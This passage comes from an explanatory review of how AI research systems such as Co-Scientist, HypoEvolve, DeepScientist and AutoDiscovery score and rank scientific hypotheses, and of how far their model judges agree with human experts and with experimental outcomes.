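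Zhang and colleagues tried the debate on one question, why typhoons suddenly change course, with three researcher agents and six rounds. One agent's score rose from a low of 33 to 38, and from the third round all three agents' scores approached the maximum. They take this as strong proof of a high-quality consensus. But the agents revised their hypotheses in response to the scores, so the increase may only mean that the revisions suited the host agent. Scores that are all close to the maximum also give the chief scientist agent little help in choosing.

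TianJi can test a hypothesis with a weather simulation, but its conclusions need checking too. One hypothesis it tested was that dry soil strengthens the pool of cold air under a squall line, a band of thunderstorms. With dry soil, the temperature deficit near the storm's core was 20.4% smaller, which suggests a weaker cold pool. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that the simulation strongly supports the hypothesis.

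### How weights change the order

Separate scores become a ranking only when someone decides how much each one counts. Suppose a judge gives two hypotheses these scores out of 10:

| | Novelty | Feasibility | Impact | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Hypothesis B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

Each total is the weighted sum of the scores. B ranks first with equal weights and A ranks first when novelty counts for 60%, although the hypotheses and the judge's opinions of them are the same in both cases.

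Both hypotheses score 7 on impact, so the weight on impact doesn't affect their order. A is 3 points ahead on novelty and 4 points behind on feasibility, so A comes first whenever the weight on novelty is more than 4/3 of the weight on feasibility. A scientist may find it easier to decide whether novelty deserves that much extra weight than to choose all three weights.

A weighted total also lets a strength make up for a weakness. If A scores 4 for feasibility because the laboratory doesn't have the right microscope, A's novelty won't help the laboratory test it. A minimum score works better for such requirements. A minimum of 5 for feasibility would exclude A whatever the weights.

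The weights can also be misleading if the judge's scores vary more on one criterion than on another. If the judge gives almost every hypothesis 8 or 9 for novelty but feasibility scores ranging from 2 to 9, feasibility will mostly determine the order, even with equal weights.

Averaging affects comparisons between systems in the same way. Shahhosseini and colleagues cite a test of GoAI, which searches a graph of connected research ideas, against an earlier method called Chain-of-Ideas. GoAI led by 0.62 points on novelty but only 0.12 on the overall average, so how large its advantage looks depends on how much the reader values novelty.

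### Selecting hypotheses by fitness

In a genetic algorithm, fitness is the score that determines which candidates survive and produce new ones. HypoEvolve calculates it from the strengths that come out of its pairwise comparisons:

fitness = *a* × log(strength) + *b*

The constants *a* and *b* only set the scale, so fitness puts the hypotheses in the same order as strength. A run lasts three generations. Once the system has picked a parent by rank, it makes a new hypothesis in two steps:

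1. With a probability of 0.6, it picks a second parent, and a language model either merges the two or uses them as inspiration for a different explanation.
2. If it skipped the second parent, it always changes the hypothesis by substituting another drug or questioning an assumption. Otherwise, it does so with a probability of 0.15.

At the end of the run, the system returns only the fittest hypothesis.

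Liu and colleagues tested HypoEvolve by having it choose from a closed list of 61 existing drugs for 34 types of cancer. They instructed the judge to prefer drugs that target something specific to the cancer, have evidence for that target and lead to a testable prediction. The instructions didn't mention novelty. In all three melanoma runs, the leading drug changed from trametinib to vemurafenib. Vemurafenib is a good match for melanoma, but it isn't a new idea because doctors already prescribe it for the disease.

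The researchers scored the final hypotheses on two measures they had not given the system. DepMap's selectivity score uses experiments that switch off genes in cancer cells to show whether a drug's target matters more to one cancer than to cancers in general. Open Targets scores the published evidence linking a drug's targets to a disease.

| Method | DepMap selectivity | Open Targets | Cost per run |
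|---|---|---|---|
| HypoEvolve | 0.171 | 0.426 | $0.56 |
| Tree of Thoughts, a branching search | 0.115 | 0.329 | $0.09 |
| A single attempt by the model | 0.039 | 0.163 | $0.004 |

The DepMap result is more convincing than the Open Targets result, where HypoEvolve's lead over Tree of Thoughts could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also tested a baseline that gives the same drug for every cancer. They chose the drug using seven cancers and tested it on the other 27. This baseline scored 0.483 on Open Targets, higher than HypoEvolve's 0.429, so a method can do well on that measure without matching the drug to the cancer. On DepMap selectivity, HypoEvolve beat the baseline by 0.092.

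Average fitness rose in all 94 runs, as expected, because the system discards the least fit hypotheses. The outside measures didn't always rise with it. The Open Targets score, adjusted for drugs that score well across many cancers, fell slightly in the last generation, from 0.072 to 0.066. Rising fitness during a run therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the biology of the hypotheses is improving at the same rate.

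### Balancing promise against exploration

If a system tests only its most promising ideas, it has no way to discover that it underestimated the others. Bayesian optimisation is a standard way to handle this when tests are expensive. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the method's two parts. A surrogate model estimates, with little computation, each candidate's value and the uncertainty in that estimate. An acquisition function then uses both to choose the next test.

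Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, apply this approach to machine-learning research. Their surrogate is a language model that reads the records of earlier work and gives each new idea three scores from 0 to 100, for utility, quality and exploration value. The system tests the idea with the highest value of

*w*ᵤ × utility + *w*_q × quality + *κ* × exploration value

The first two terms represent the expected value of the idea, and *κ* (kappa) sets how much the system favours unfamiliar territory. Take two invented ideas, with *w*ᵤ and *w*_q both set to 1:

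| | Utility | Quality | Exploration value | Total if *κ* = 0.5 | Total if *κ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea C | 80 | 70 | 20 | 160 | 170 |
| Idea D | 50 | 60 | 90 | 155 | 200 |

The system tests the safer idea C first with the lower *κ* and D first with the higher one. The formula has no term for the time or other resources an experiment needs, so a five-hour experiment has the same priority as a ten-minute one.

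In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the uncertainty is estimated from the data and is greatest where there are few results. In DeepScientist, a language model assigns the exploration value, so a higher *κ* gives more weight to hypotheses that the model rates as unexplored.

The system ran for about a month on three tasks and used more than 20,000 GPU hours. An idea counted as successful if it beat the best existing method the researchers had given the system as a starting point.

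| Task | Ideas generated | Ideas tested | Successful ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting text written by AI | 2,472 | 600 | 7 |
| Finding which agent caused a failure | 1,077 | 196 | 12 |
| Making language models run faster | 1,330 | 312 | 2 |
| Total | 4,879 | 1,108 | 21 |

About 2% of the tested ideas succeeded. To check whether the selection rule helped, Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task, and the success rate was effectively zero. If random ideas were as good as selected ones, 100 tests would still produce no successes about half the time for faster models and about 30% of the time for text detection, but only about 0.2% of the time for finding the faulty agent. Most of the evidence for the rule therefore comes from the faulty-agent task.

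A test may also fail for reasons unrelated to the idea's merit. Experts examined 300 failures and found that about 60% had ended early because of programming errors. Weng and colleagues conclude that this kind of mass testing suits fields with quick experiments, and that people still need to lead the choice of ideas in expensive work such as making new drugs.

Other developers have found different ways to make room for exploration. *Idea Search* doesn't ask a model how unexplored an idea is, but counts how often the system has tried it. *Idea Search* (2026) gives each idea a score of

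1/*r* + (*α*/*N*) × √(ln(1 + *T*) / (1 + *t*))

Here *r* is the idea's rank, *N* is the number of ideas, *t* is how many times the system has implemented this idea and *T* is the total for all ideas. The system implements every idea at least once. After that, it explores little at the default setting of *α* = 1. With ten ideas, the rank term is 0.5 higher for the first idea than for the second, and the other term can't make up that difference in any realistic run. If the system has done 20 implementations, five of the top idea and one of the second, the user would have to set *α* to about 10 for the system to implement the second idea next.

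*ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a simpler method. Each round includes a fixed number of untested ideas alongside ideas that the system has improved using earlier results. A user can understand this quota without any mathematics, though the system still fills it in order of novelty score.

A person can also filter the ideas before any testing. CodeScientist, another system that runs its own experiments, tested 100 ideas without human input, and only two results passed its developers' internal review. *CodeScientist* (2025) cites this low pass rate as the reason for first narrowing the list to the ideas most likely to produce discoveries.

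### Choosing results that would change a model's belief

DeepScientist searches for the best method for a task. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes this kind of search from active learning, which chooses evidence that will improve a model. AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is closer to active learning. It pursues hypotheses whose test results change a language model's belief (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025). The user supplies a dataset, a description of it and a limit on the number of hypotheses, but no research question.

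"Belief" here means how often the model says that a hypothesis is true. The software asks *n* times and gets *k* "true" answers. It represents the result as a beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each value between 0 and 1 is:

belief before the test = Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*)

An agent then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis on the data. The software shows the model the results, asks *n* more times and adds the *j* new "true" answers to the old ones:

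belief after the test = Beta(1 + *k* + *j*, 1 + 2*n* − *k* − *j*)

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one has moved from the other. A result counts as surprising only if the average belief also crosses a threshold, normally 0.5. The search then receives a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. These invented cases use ten questions before the test and ten after:

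| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Average belief before | Average belief after | Bayesian surprise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.43 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 1 |

In the second case, the model answers "false" more often than "true" after seeing the results, but its earlier answers keep the average above 0.5. In the third, the model's answers start out about evenly split and barely change, yet the search gets the full reward. A scientist reading AutoDiscovery's results should therefore look at the size of the surprise as well as whether it counted.

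The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new hypothesis draws on the results in the branch above it. To decide where to continue, it calculates

surprising results in the branch / visits to the branch + *C* × √(2 × log(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

With a higher *C*, the search tries rarely visited branches more often. If *C* is 0, it always follows the branch with the best results so far.

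Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 21 datasets from fields including biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprising results than other search strategies. They then asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in science and technology to assess hypotheses from four of the datasets. About 67% of the hypotheses found through Bayesian surprise also surprised these assessors, compared with 21% when the search used the model's ratings of usefulness and 15% when it used ratings of interestingness.

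However, people didn't rate surprising hypotheses as more interesting or useful. Average ratings for all the search methods ranged from 0.73 to 0.76 for interestingness and from 0.78 to 0.80 for usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to how subjective those qualities are. It could also mean that scientists are not much more likely to want to pursue a hypothesis because it is surprising.

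A search that rewards unexpected results would also tend to pick out false positives. If all 500 hypotheses were false and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 25 would appear to be true. In a sample from one dataset, assessors judged 98% of the experiments valid. But a valid test can still give a false positive, so a surprising result needs to be tested on a second dataset.

### Which weights a scientist can see and change

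Each method settles some question that a scientist might have wanted to answer:

| System | What the ranking settles | What the scientist can change |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | What makes an idea promising | The research area and, in the first version, the starting code |
| TianJi | What the host agent rewards and which hypothesis wins | The topic, the agents' specialties and the number of rounds |
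| HypoEvolve | Whether a good match matters more than a new idea | The judge's instructions, the number of hypotheses and the number of generations |
| DeepScientist | How much testing to spend on unfamiliar ideas | The three weights, *w*ᵤ, *w*_q and *κ* |
| AutoDiscovery | Which questions to ask of the data | The dataset, the limit on hypotheses, the threshold and *C* |

Only DeepScientist has an explicit weight for each of its scores. Changing the settings of DeepScientist, HypoEvolve or AutoDiscovery may require editing code or prompts, so a scientist who doesn't program might need help. AutoDiscovery's code is public, and Weng and colleagues promised to release the parts of DeepScientist that choose and test ideas.

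If a system records separate scores, the scientist can also change their weights after the run. DeepScientist keeps its untested ideas and their three scores, so someone who disagreed with its priorities could re-rank about 3,800 ideas without generating new ones. HypoEvolve's fitness is a single number, so a scientist who wanted novelty to count for more would have to change the judge's instructions and run the search again. But re-ranking can't recover ideas that a system never developed because their parent ideas scored badly under the old weights.

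## Checking whether the ranking can be trusted

A scientist can change the weights on a judge's scores, but no choice of weights will help if the judge can't tell good hypotheses from bad ones. If a system rates its own later work above its earlier work, that is weak evidence that its judge can. It is stronger evidence if the judge picks the right answers to questions with known answers, or agrees with experts on open ones. The best evidence would be that high-ranked ideas do better than low-ranked ones when people carry them out, but few studies have tested this.

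### Ratings that rise during a run

Gottweis and colleagues see the rise in ratings over Co-Scientist's 203 test runs as a sign that the hypotheses improve with more computing time. They point out that the system doesn't directly optimise the rating.

However, the judge's decisions also shape the later hypotheses, so these should suit the judge better whether or not they are better science.

Suppose the judge tends to rate hypotheses higher when they name specific molecules. The early winners would name more molecules than the losers, the Meta-review agent would recommend naming them, and later hypotheses would name even more. Ratings would rise even if the molecules were wrong.

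*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* argues that AI research systems differ in whether their evaluators are independent, reliable and grounded in the world. In Co-Scientist, the judge that ranks hypotheses isn't independent of the component that writes them, since both run on Gemini models. The rising ratings do show that refinement improves hypotheses by the judge's standards. If the ratings had stayed flat, there would be little reason to run the system for longer.

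### Questions with known answers

Gottweis and colleagues checked the tournament's ratings against correctness on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal, let it generate and rank answers, and grouped the answers into 50-point rating bands. Answers in higher bands were more often correct. Higher-ranked answers were also more accurate on average within individual questions, so the pattern wasn't only due to some questions being easier.

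The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This figure depends on both how well the model answers questions and how well the judge chooses between answers, so it doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

Exam questions also differ from open hypotheses in that their answers are already known, and the facts needed to find them are mostly in the literature the model learned from. A judge that always prefers the answer closest to established knowledge should therefore do well on an exam. But the same preference could lead it to reject the best new hypothesis about the cause of ALS because that hypothesis contradicts most papers.

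Gottweis and colleagues also built a test closer to real research. They took 200 examples from recent papers on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review, and asked the system to rediscover a hypothesis from each paper. The papers appeared after the model's training data ended, and the researchers filtered search results so that the system couldn't look up the answer.

They used this set and GPQA in their ablation study, in which they removed or changed parts of the system to see what each contributes. Some results are given as AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a correct idea gets a higher review score than an incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

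| What the researchers measured | Without the part | With the part |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty score for already published ideas, with and without web search | 6.14 out of 10 | 2.38 out of 10 |
| Correctness score for the same ideas, with and without web search | 7.4 out of 10 | 8.46 out of 10 |
| AUC of reviews on GPQA, with and without web search | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| AUC of reviews on GPQA, with and without Meta-review guidance | 0.629 | 0.634 |
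| AUC of reviews on the recent papers, with and without Meta-review guidance | 0.521 | 0.597 |
| Share of GPQA questions where the best answer was correct, with and without refinement | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Best quality score on the recent papers, with and without refinement | 4.7 out of 10 | 5.6 out of 10 |

The most worrying figure is the AUC of 0.521 on the recent papers, which means that a review written without Meta-review guidance scored the correct idea above an incorrect one only about 52% of the time. Guidance raised this to about 60%, which is still modest. The judge reads these reviews before it compares two hypotheses, so it often starts from poor information. It also reads the hypotheses themselves, so its choices may be more accurate than the review scores.

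The novelty result is the clearest, but the test was fairly easy. The search had no date cut-off, so the agent could find the paper an idea came from. Recognising an idea that overlaps with three papers in different fields would be harder. The rise in the correctness score is even less informative. The researchers treated every idea in that test as correct, so a reviewer that gave everything 10 out of 10 would have got the best result.

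Refinement may not have improved the GPQA answers. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 11. The gain in quality score was more clearly above zero, but an automatic evaluation produced that score.

In the ablation study, Gottweis and colleagues also ran 2,000 matches in both orders to test whether the judge's preference depended on which idea came first. With the simple comparison prompt and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge tended to favour the second idea. The debate prompt almost eliminated this bias and was also more accurate in matches between highly rated ideas.

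Co-Scientist uses debates only for top-ranked hypotheses. A new hypothesis may have to win several simple comparisons before it gets a debate, so a good one could lose them and drop in the ranking because it came first in the prompt.

### Eleven goals judged by experts

Open hypotheses have no known answers to check against, so researchers usually ask experts to judge them. For 11 of the 15 biomedical goals, experts compared Co-Scientist's output with that of three other language models without knowing which was which. According to the main text, these experts had also written the goals.

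The evaluators ranked the four outputs from best to worst and rated each for novelty and impact. Co-Scientist had the best average rank (2.36) and the highest ratings for both novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

If the experts had ranked the outputs at random, each system would have had an average rank of about 2.5. Co-Scientist averaged 2.36, and because the four averages add up to 10, the other three systems averaged 2.55. Assuming one ranking per goal, Co-Scientist's 11 ranks add up to 26. Random ranking would give a total of 27.5 on average, and 26 or lower about 40% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a small advantage for Co-Scientist or with none.

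Gottweis and colleagues also had four language models rank the outputs for all 15 goals, and all four ranked Co-Scientist first. Two of the four were OpenAI models, so a Gemini model's bias towards Gemini outputs can't fully explain the result. The researchers note that the experts' preferences match the ratings, but say they need larger studies to draw reliable conclusions.

A scientist reading a shortlist mainly wants to know whether the hypothesis ranked first is better than the one ranked tenth. The experts compared whole systems, so even a clear win would not have answered that question.

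A larger evaluation has the same limitation. Nine cancer and blood specialists, in two groups, assessed 78 of Co-Scientist's drug proposals and mostly rated them highly. The two groups' ratings agreed well, with a correlation of 0.745. But an oncologist had already removed implausible proposals, and the specialists didn't compare highly ranked proposals with poorly ranked ones.

### Whether model judges agree with scientists

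The first large test of this question, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), also shows how a promising judge can fail. The researchers recruited more than 100 specialists in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text. Forty-nine of them each wrote an idea, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, after which experts could no longer tell which ideas were human. Seventy-nine reviewers then scored them blind.

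The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since most of the researchers came up with theirs during the study.

Before having the agent choose its ideas with a tournament, Si and colleagues tested the tournament's judge on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, rewritten as project proposals. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the judge picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. In a trial with five rounds of comparisons, the ten highest-ranked papers had an average review score of 6.42 and the ten lowest-ranked had 4.69.

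The same judge did much worse on the new ideas. Si and colleagues checked whether it could separate the reviewers' top quarter of ideas from their bottom quarter. It was right 53.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. Four other automatic judges scored between 43.3% and 51.7%. One researcher also selected the agent's best ideas by hand, and only 17 of those 49 selections matched the judge's.

Human reviewers found the task hard too. When the researchers split them into two groups, one group's scores predicted the other's 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the conference papers. People may agree more about a finished paper because they can see the results. Similarly, a judge tested on published papers could look more reliable than it will be on untested hypotheses.

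These models are now old, but the largest test from 2026 was also discouraging. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the background and central puzzle of the scientists' own recent papers. Across biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea.

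Three language models then rated the hypotheses using the same instructions. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any quality, so they explained at most about 12% of the variation. The models gave almost everything a score in the upper middle of the scale. Telling them to use extreme scores made little difference.

Bao and colleagues also used the ratings to form pairs of hypotheses in which a scientist had rated one higher than the other. One of the models, which could search the web, agreed with the scientists on 43% of pairs for novelty, 41% for feasibility and 55% for probability. As a rough comparison, two reviewers of the same conference papers agree on which is better about 61% of the time.

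This test differs somewhat from Co-Scientist's tournament because the models scored each hypothesis separately, and the researchers then compared the scores. Judging both hypotheses together might reveal differences that two nearly identical scores don't show. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Several smaller studies are more encouraging. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) compared model judges with two human annotators. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) made the same comparison for research reports written by AI systems, with five people judging each of ten pairs. In *Before the Action* (2026), experts and a model judge each made 1,500 comparisons of hypotheses, and the researchers used these to rank the competing systems. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts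 recheck a sample of its judges' decisions without seeing what the judges had decided.

| Study | What the judge assessed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Night Science* | Pairs of research proposals | 77% on impact, about 72% on originality |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Pairs of completed research reports | 68% with individual experts |
| *Before the Action* | Hypotheses, used to rank systems | Rank correlation of 0.90 overall and 0.53 in biomedicine |
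| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws?* | Scientific laws proposed by models | Within the range of agreement between experts |
| Bao and colleagues | Hypotheses related to scientists' own papers | Correlation of 0.35 at most |

Differences between these studies explain some of the gap. The figures for proposals come from about 60 judgments on each quality, and the 95% confidence interval for the 50 judgments of reports runs from 54% to 80%. The reports also included finished work, which is easier to assess than an idea. A proposed law is easier to check than most hypotheses about a disease, because a judge can compare its form with a known equation.

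The correlation of 0.90 in *Before the Action* is for a ranking of systems, which can be accurate even when individual judgments are unreliable. Suppose one system's hypotheses are always better than another's, and the judge picks the better hypothesis 60% of the time. After 100 independent comparisons, the judge would put the better system ahead about 97% of the time. But a scientist who used one comparison to choose between two hypotheses would pick the worse one 40% of the time. In biomedicine, where scientists have used Co-Scientist most, even the ranking of systems matched the experts' ranking much less closely.

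Bao's study is the closest to a scientist's situation, because specialists judged several hypotheses on a problem they knew well. It suggests that a general-purpose judge is a poor guide to what a particular scientist would think of a hypothesis. A judge trained on scientists' ratings can do better. The researchers trained a small model this way, and its biology version matched the scientists on 69% of new pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability.

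A ranking that matches scientists' judgments can still be wrong. Bao and colleagues found that scientists considered hypotheses more similar to their own to be more feasible and probable but less novel, and were more willing to pursue them. A judge trained on these ratings could learn the same preferences.

### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested the reviewers' scores by having researchers carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea from the earlier study. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI agent. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

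| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards, although the later differences could be due to chance in an analysis that counts each idea once. The study gives stronger evidence that the AI ideas lost more points than the human ideas on every measure.

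Individual ideas' scores before and after the experiments were weakly correlated in most cases. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to do worse. A model judge that agreed perfectly with these reviewers would therefore have predicted poorly which projects would succeed.

The reviewers' comments help explain this. When reading only the idea, reviewers often assumed the method would work and scored it accordingly. Once they had the finished paper, they looked at whether the method had worked and noticed missing comparisons, high computing requirements and unsuitable measurements.

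One AI idea had impressed reviewers partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. To save time and money, the researcher replaced the native speakers with a language-model judge, which a later reviewer criticised. Similar changes affected six AI ideas, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

All the ideas were about prompting language models and came from a 2024 agent, so the size of the drop may be different in biology or with newer systems. But a biologist reading a shortlist also has to imagine the results, and a confident description of an experiment can make it seem more likely to succeed than it is.

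Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict whether an idea will work, and cite Wen and colleagues, who used papers with known results. Such a predictor could save a lot of laboratory time, but it would need careful testing, because the paper that reports the outcome may be in the model's training data and the model could reproduce the result without predicting it. A fair test would use experiments that finished after the model's training data ended, and would include failures, which scientists publish less often.

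DeepScientist's comparison between selected ideas and random ones also tested a ranking by its results, though most of the evidence came from one task.

### Ideas that already exist

A hypothesis that repeats published work can do well in a tournament. It is likely to be plausible and testable, because someone has already developed it and perhaps tested it. If the judge doesn't detect the source, it may also rate the hypothesis as novel.

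In the 2024 study, expert reviewers linked to existing papers in 80 of the 298 reviews to show that an idea wasn't new. The reviews covered human ideas as well as AI ones, so researchers also propose things that others have done. Finding the overlap takes time and knowledge of the field, and the reviewers spent about half an hour on each review.

Web search helps, as the test with published ideas showed, but Co-Scientist relies on open-access literature and can miss earlier work behind a paywall. It also has little access to negative results. A laboratory may have already tested the same idea, found nothing and never published the result.

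Bao and colleagues tested several measures of how much a hypothesis differs from earlier text, including the share of unfamiliar word sequences and the distance in meaning between the hypothesis and its background. All of them did about as well as chance at predicting which hypothesis a scientist would consider more novel.

The scientist should therefore check a promising hypothesis by hand, and search for its parts separately. For a drug proposal, the searches might pair the disease with the drug's target, the disease with the drug, and the target with related diseases. Co-Scientist's own review of KIRA6 for leukaemia included this kind of detail, which is more useful to a scientist than a novelty score. It found that researchers had already studied the drug's target in leukaemia, but not with that drug, and rated the idea as moderately novel.

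### Checks a scientist can run

Published studies can't show whether a judge works for a particular laboratory's question. A scientist can test that with a few hours' work, ideally before using the ranking to plan an experiment.

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) lists common biases in model judges, including preferences for a particular position, longer text and conventional ideas. The first two are easy to test. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which reviews written by language models gave too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty.

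If the system doesn't allow extra comparisons, the scientist can copy the hypotheses into an ordinary chatbot with a comparison prompt, such as the one Gottweis and colleagues published. This tests a similar judge rather than the system's own.

Scientists can check whether presentation order affects the ranking by having the judge compare 20 pairs of hypotheses from near the shortlist cut-off twice, with the order within each pair reversed the second time. If the judge picks a different hypothesis when the order changes, the pair counts as a tie. If this happens in eight of the 20 pairs, small differences in rank near the cut-off mean very little.

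To test for a preference for length, have a model shorten the longer hypothesis without removing any of its claims, then repeat the comparison.

Scientists can check how consistent a ranking is by having the system rank the same hypotheses again. Rerunning the whole system would produce different hypotheses, so the two rankings wouldn't be comparable. With 100 hypotheses, two random rankings would share one of their top ten on average. If the real rankings share eight, the judge is fairly consistent, but if they share three, a scientist who tests only the top few is partly relying on luck.

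A judge can rank hypotheses consistently and still be wrong. If it always rates conventional ideas higher, it will produce much the same ranking every time, and averaging more comparisons won't remove that bias.

**A second model** from a different developer should also judge the hypotheses, as in Robin. If the two models disagree about a hypothesis, the scientist should read it and both explanations, because one model may have detected a flaw that the other missed. Agreement is less informative because language models are trained on much of the same text. Bao and colleagues warn that agreement between models may reflect shared assumptions more than shared standards.

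**Adding hypotheses with known outcomes** is the most useful check for a laboratory with unpublished results. The good hypotheses could be findings it has confirmed but not yet published, and the bad ones plausible ideas that its experiments have ruled out. All of them should match the system's hypotheses in length and style. The scientist could also include a reworded version of a published idea to see whether the novelty review detects it.

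With five good and five bad hypotheses, there are 25 ways to pair a good one with a bad one. The scientist counts how many of these pairs the ranking puts in the right order:

| Pairs in the right order | Equivalent AUC | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or 13 | About 0.5 | No better than chance |
| 17 | 0.68 | Too few hypotheses to tell |
| 21 or more | 0.84 or more | Happens by chance less than 5% of the time |

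In Co-Scientist, the scientist can enter these as seed hypotheses, but should do so in a separate run. Otherwise, the Evolution agent might develop one of the bad ideas or combine a confirmed finding with new ideas, making the real shortlist harder to interpret. The laboratory should also check whether it is allowed to upload unpublished results.

**Scientists can check the ranking by asking colleagues to rank a sample blind.** They choose four hypotheses each from the top, middle and bottom of the list, remove the ratings, shuffle the hypotheses and rewrite them in the same style. Two colleagues then rank all 12 independently. Across the 66 possible pairs, the scientists can compare how often the colleagues agree with each other and how often each agrees with the system.

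If the colleagues agree with each other on 45 pairs and the system's ranking matches each colleague's choices on about 44, it ranks about as well as another colleague would. If it matches on only 34, its ranking is close to random by their standards. At least one of the colleagues should work on a different approach, since scientists tend to favour ideas like their own.

If a ranking fails these checks, the scientist can still use the hypotheses as an unordered collection, preferably reading them in random order with the ratings hidden, so that the first few don't get most of the attention.

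## Giving feedback during and between runs

A scientist who finds a fault in a hypothesis or its ranking may want the system to correct it and carry on. Emami and colleagues sorted 19 AI research systems by the main channel through which people can give feedback:

| Channel | What the scientist does | Number of systems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Judges the report or paper after the run | 7 | Kosmos |
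| Between phases | Reviews or edits the results of one phase before the next begins | 4 | Co-Scientist |
| Research plan | Criticises or approves the plan that the agents will carry out | 4 | Organa |
| Interruption | Steps in at any point during the run | 4 | freephdlabor |

By the researchers' classification, people mainly assess the output in 11 of the systems, give instructions in five, and edit or fix the work themselves in three. They conclude that most systems leave people to set goals and verify work, and few support the continuing exchange colleagues have on a joint project.

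The counts are only a rough guide, because the 19 systems are a selection and some support more than one channel. For example, *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a system in the finished-product group that runs on Agent Laboratory, which is in the between-phases group.

### Judging a finished report

A Kosmos run ends with a report in which every statement cites code or a published paper. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in these reports accurate. At that rate, a report with 50 statements would contain about ten inaccurate ones that the scientist who ran Kosmos has to find.

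Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* says users can trace every conclusion to the lines of code or literature passages behind it. A scientist can use this to check the few statements on which the next experiment depends. Tracing is less useful for finding omissions, because citations lead to the data the system used, and the problem may be in data it ignored.

*AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes how a molecular geneticist at Stanford University gave Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished two types of DNA region. After the geneticist corrected this, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed before.

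A single column can determine whether an analysis finds an effect. Suppose a chemical mark on DNA is 10% more common in cancer cells in one type of region and 10% less common in the other. If the two types are equally common in the data, an analysis that pools them will find no change, even though the code runs correctly and every statement about the average is accurate.

张 doesn't name the feature or explain how the geneticist entered the correction, and one success can't show how often corrections lead to findings. Still, in this case the geneticist helped make the new finding possible by contributing knowledge of the data, without having to suspect the finding beforehand.

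Scientists can look for this kind of omission without reading all the code. They can list the columns in the dataset, search the code for each name, and ask why the system left out any that seem important. If they already know that a column matters, they can explain it in the objective and avoid an extra run.

If a system takes feedback only on the finished product, the scientist has to start another run to act on a correction. The second run may not repeat the parts of the first that the scientist liked, so the new objective should include any results worth keeping as well as the correction. Some people Pan and colleagues interviewed about web-research tools had a similar problem: they could ask a follow-up question after the report, but had trouble getting back to the material from the first round when they wanted to redirect the second.

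### Editing the work between phases

Denario divides a research project into phases, with a separate software module for each. It stores each module's inputs and outputs in Markdown, a plain-text format that people can read and edit. The scientist can edit the output of one phase and let the system resume from the edited version.

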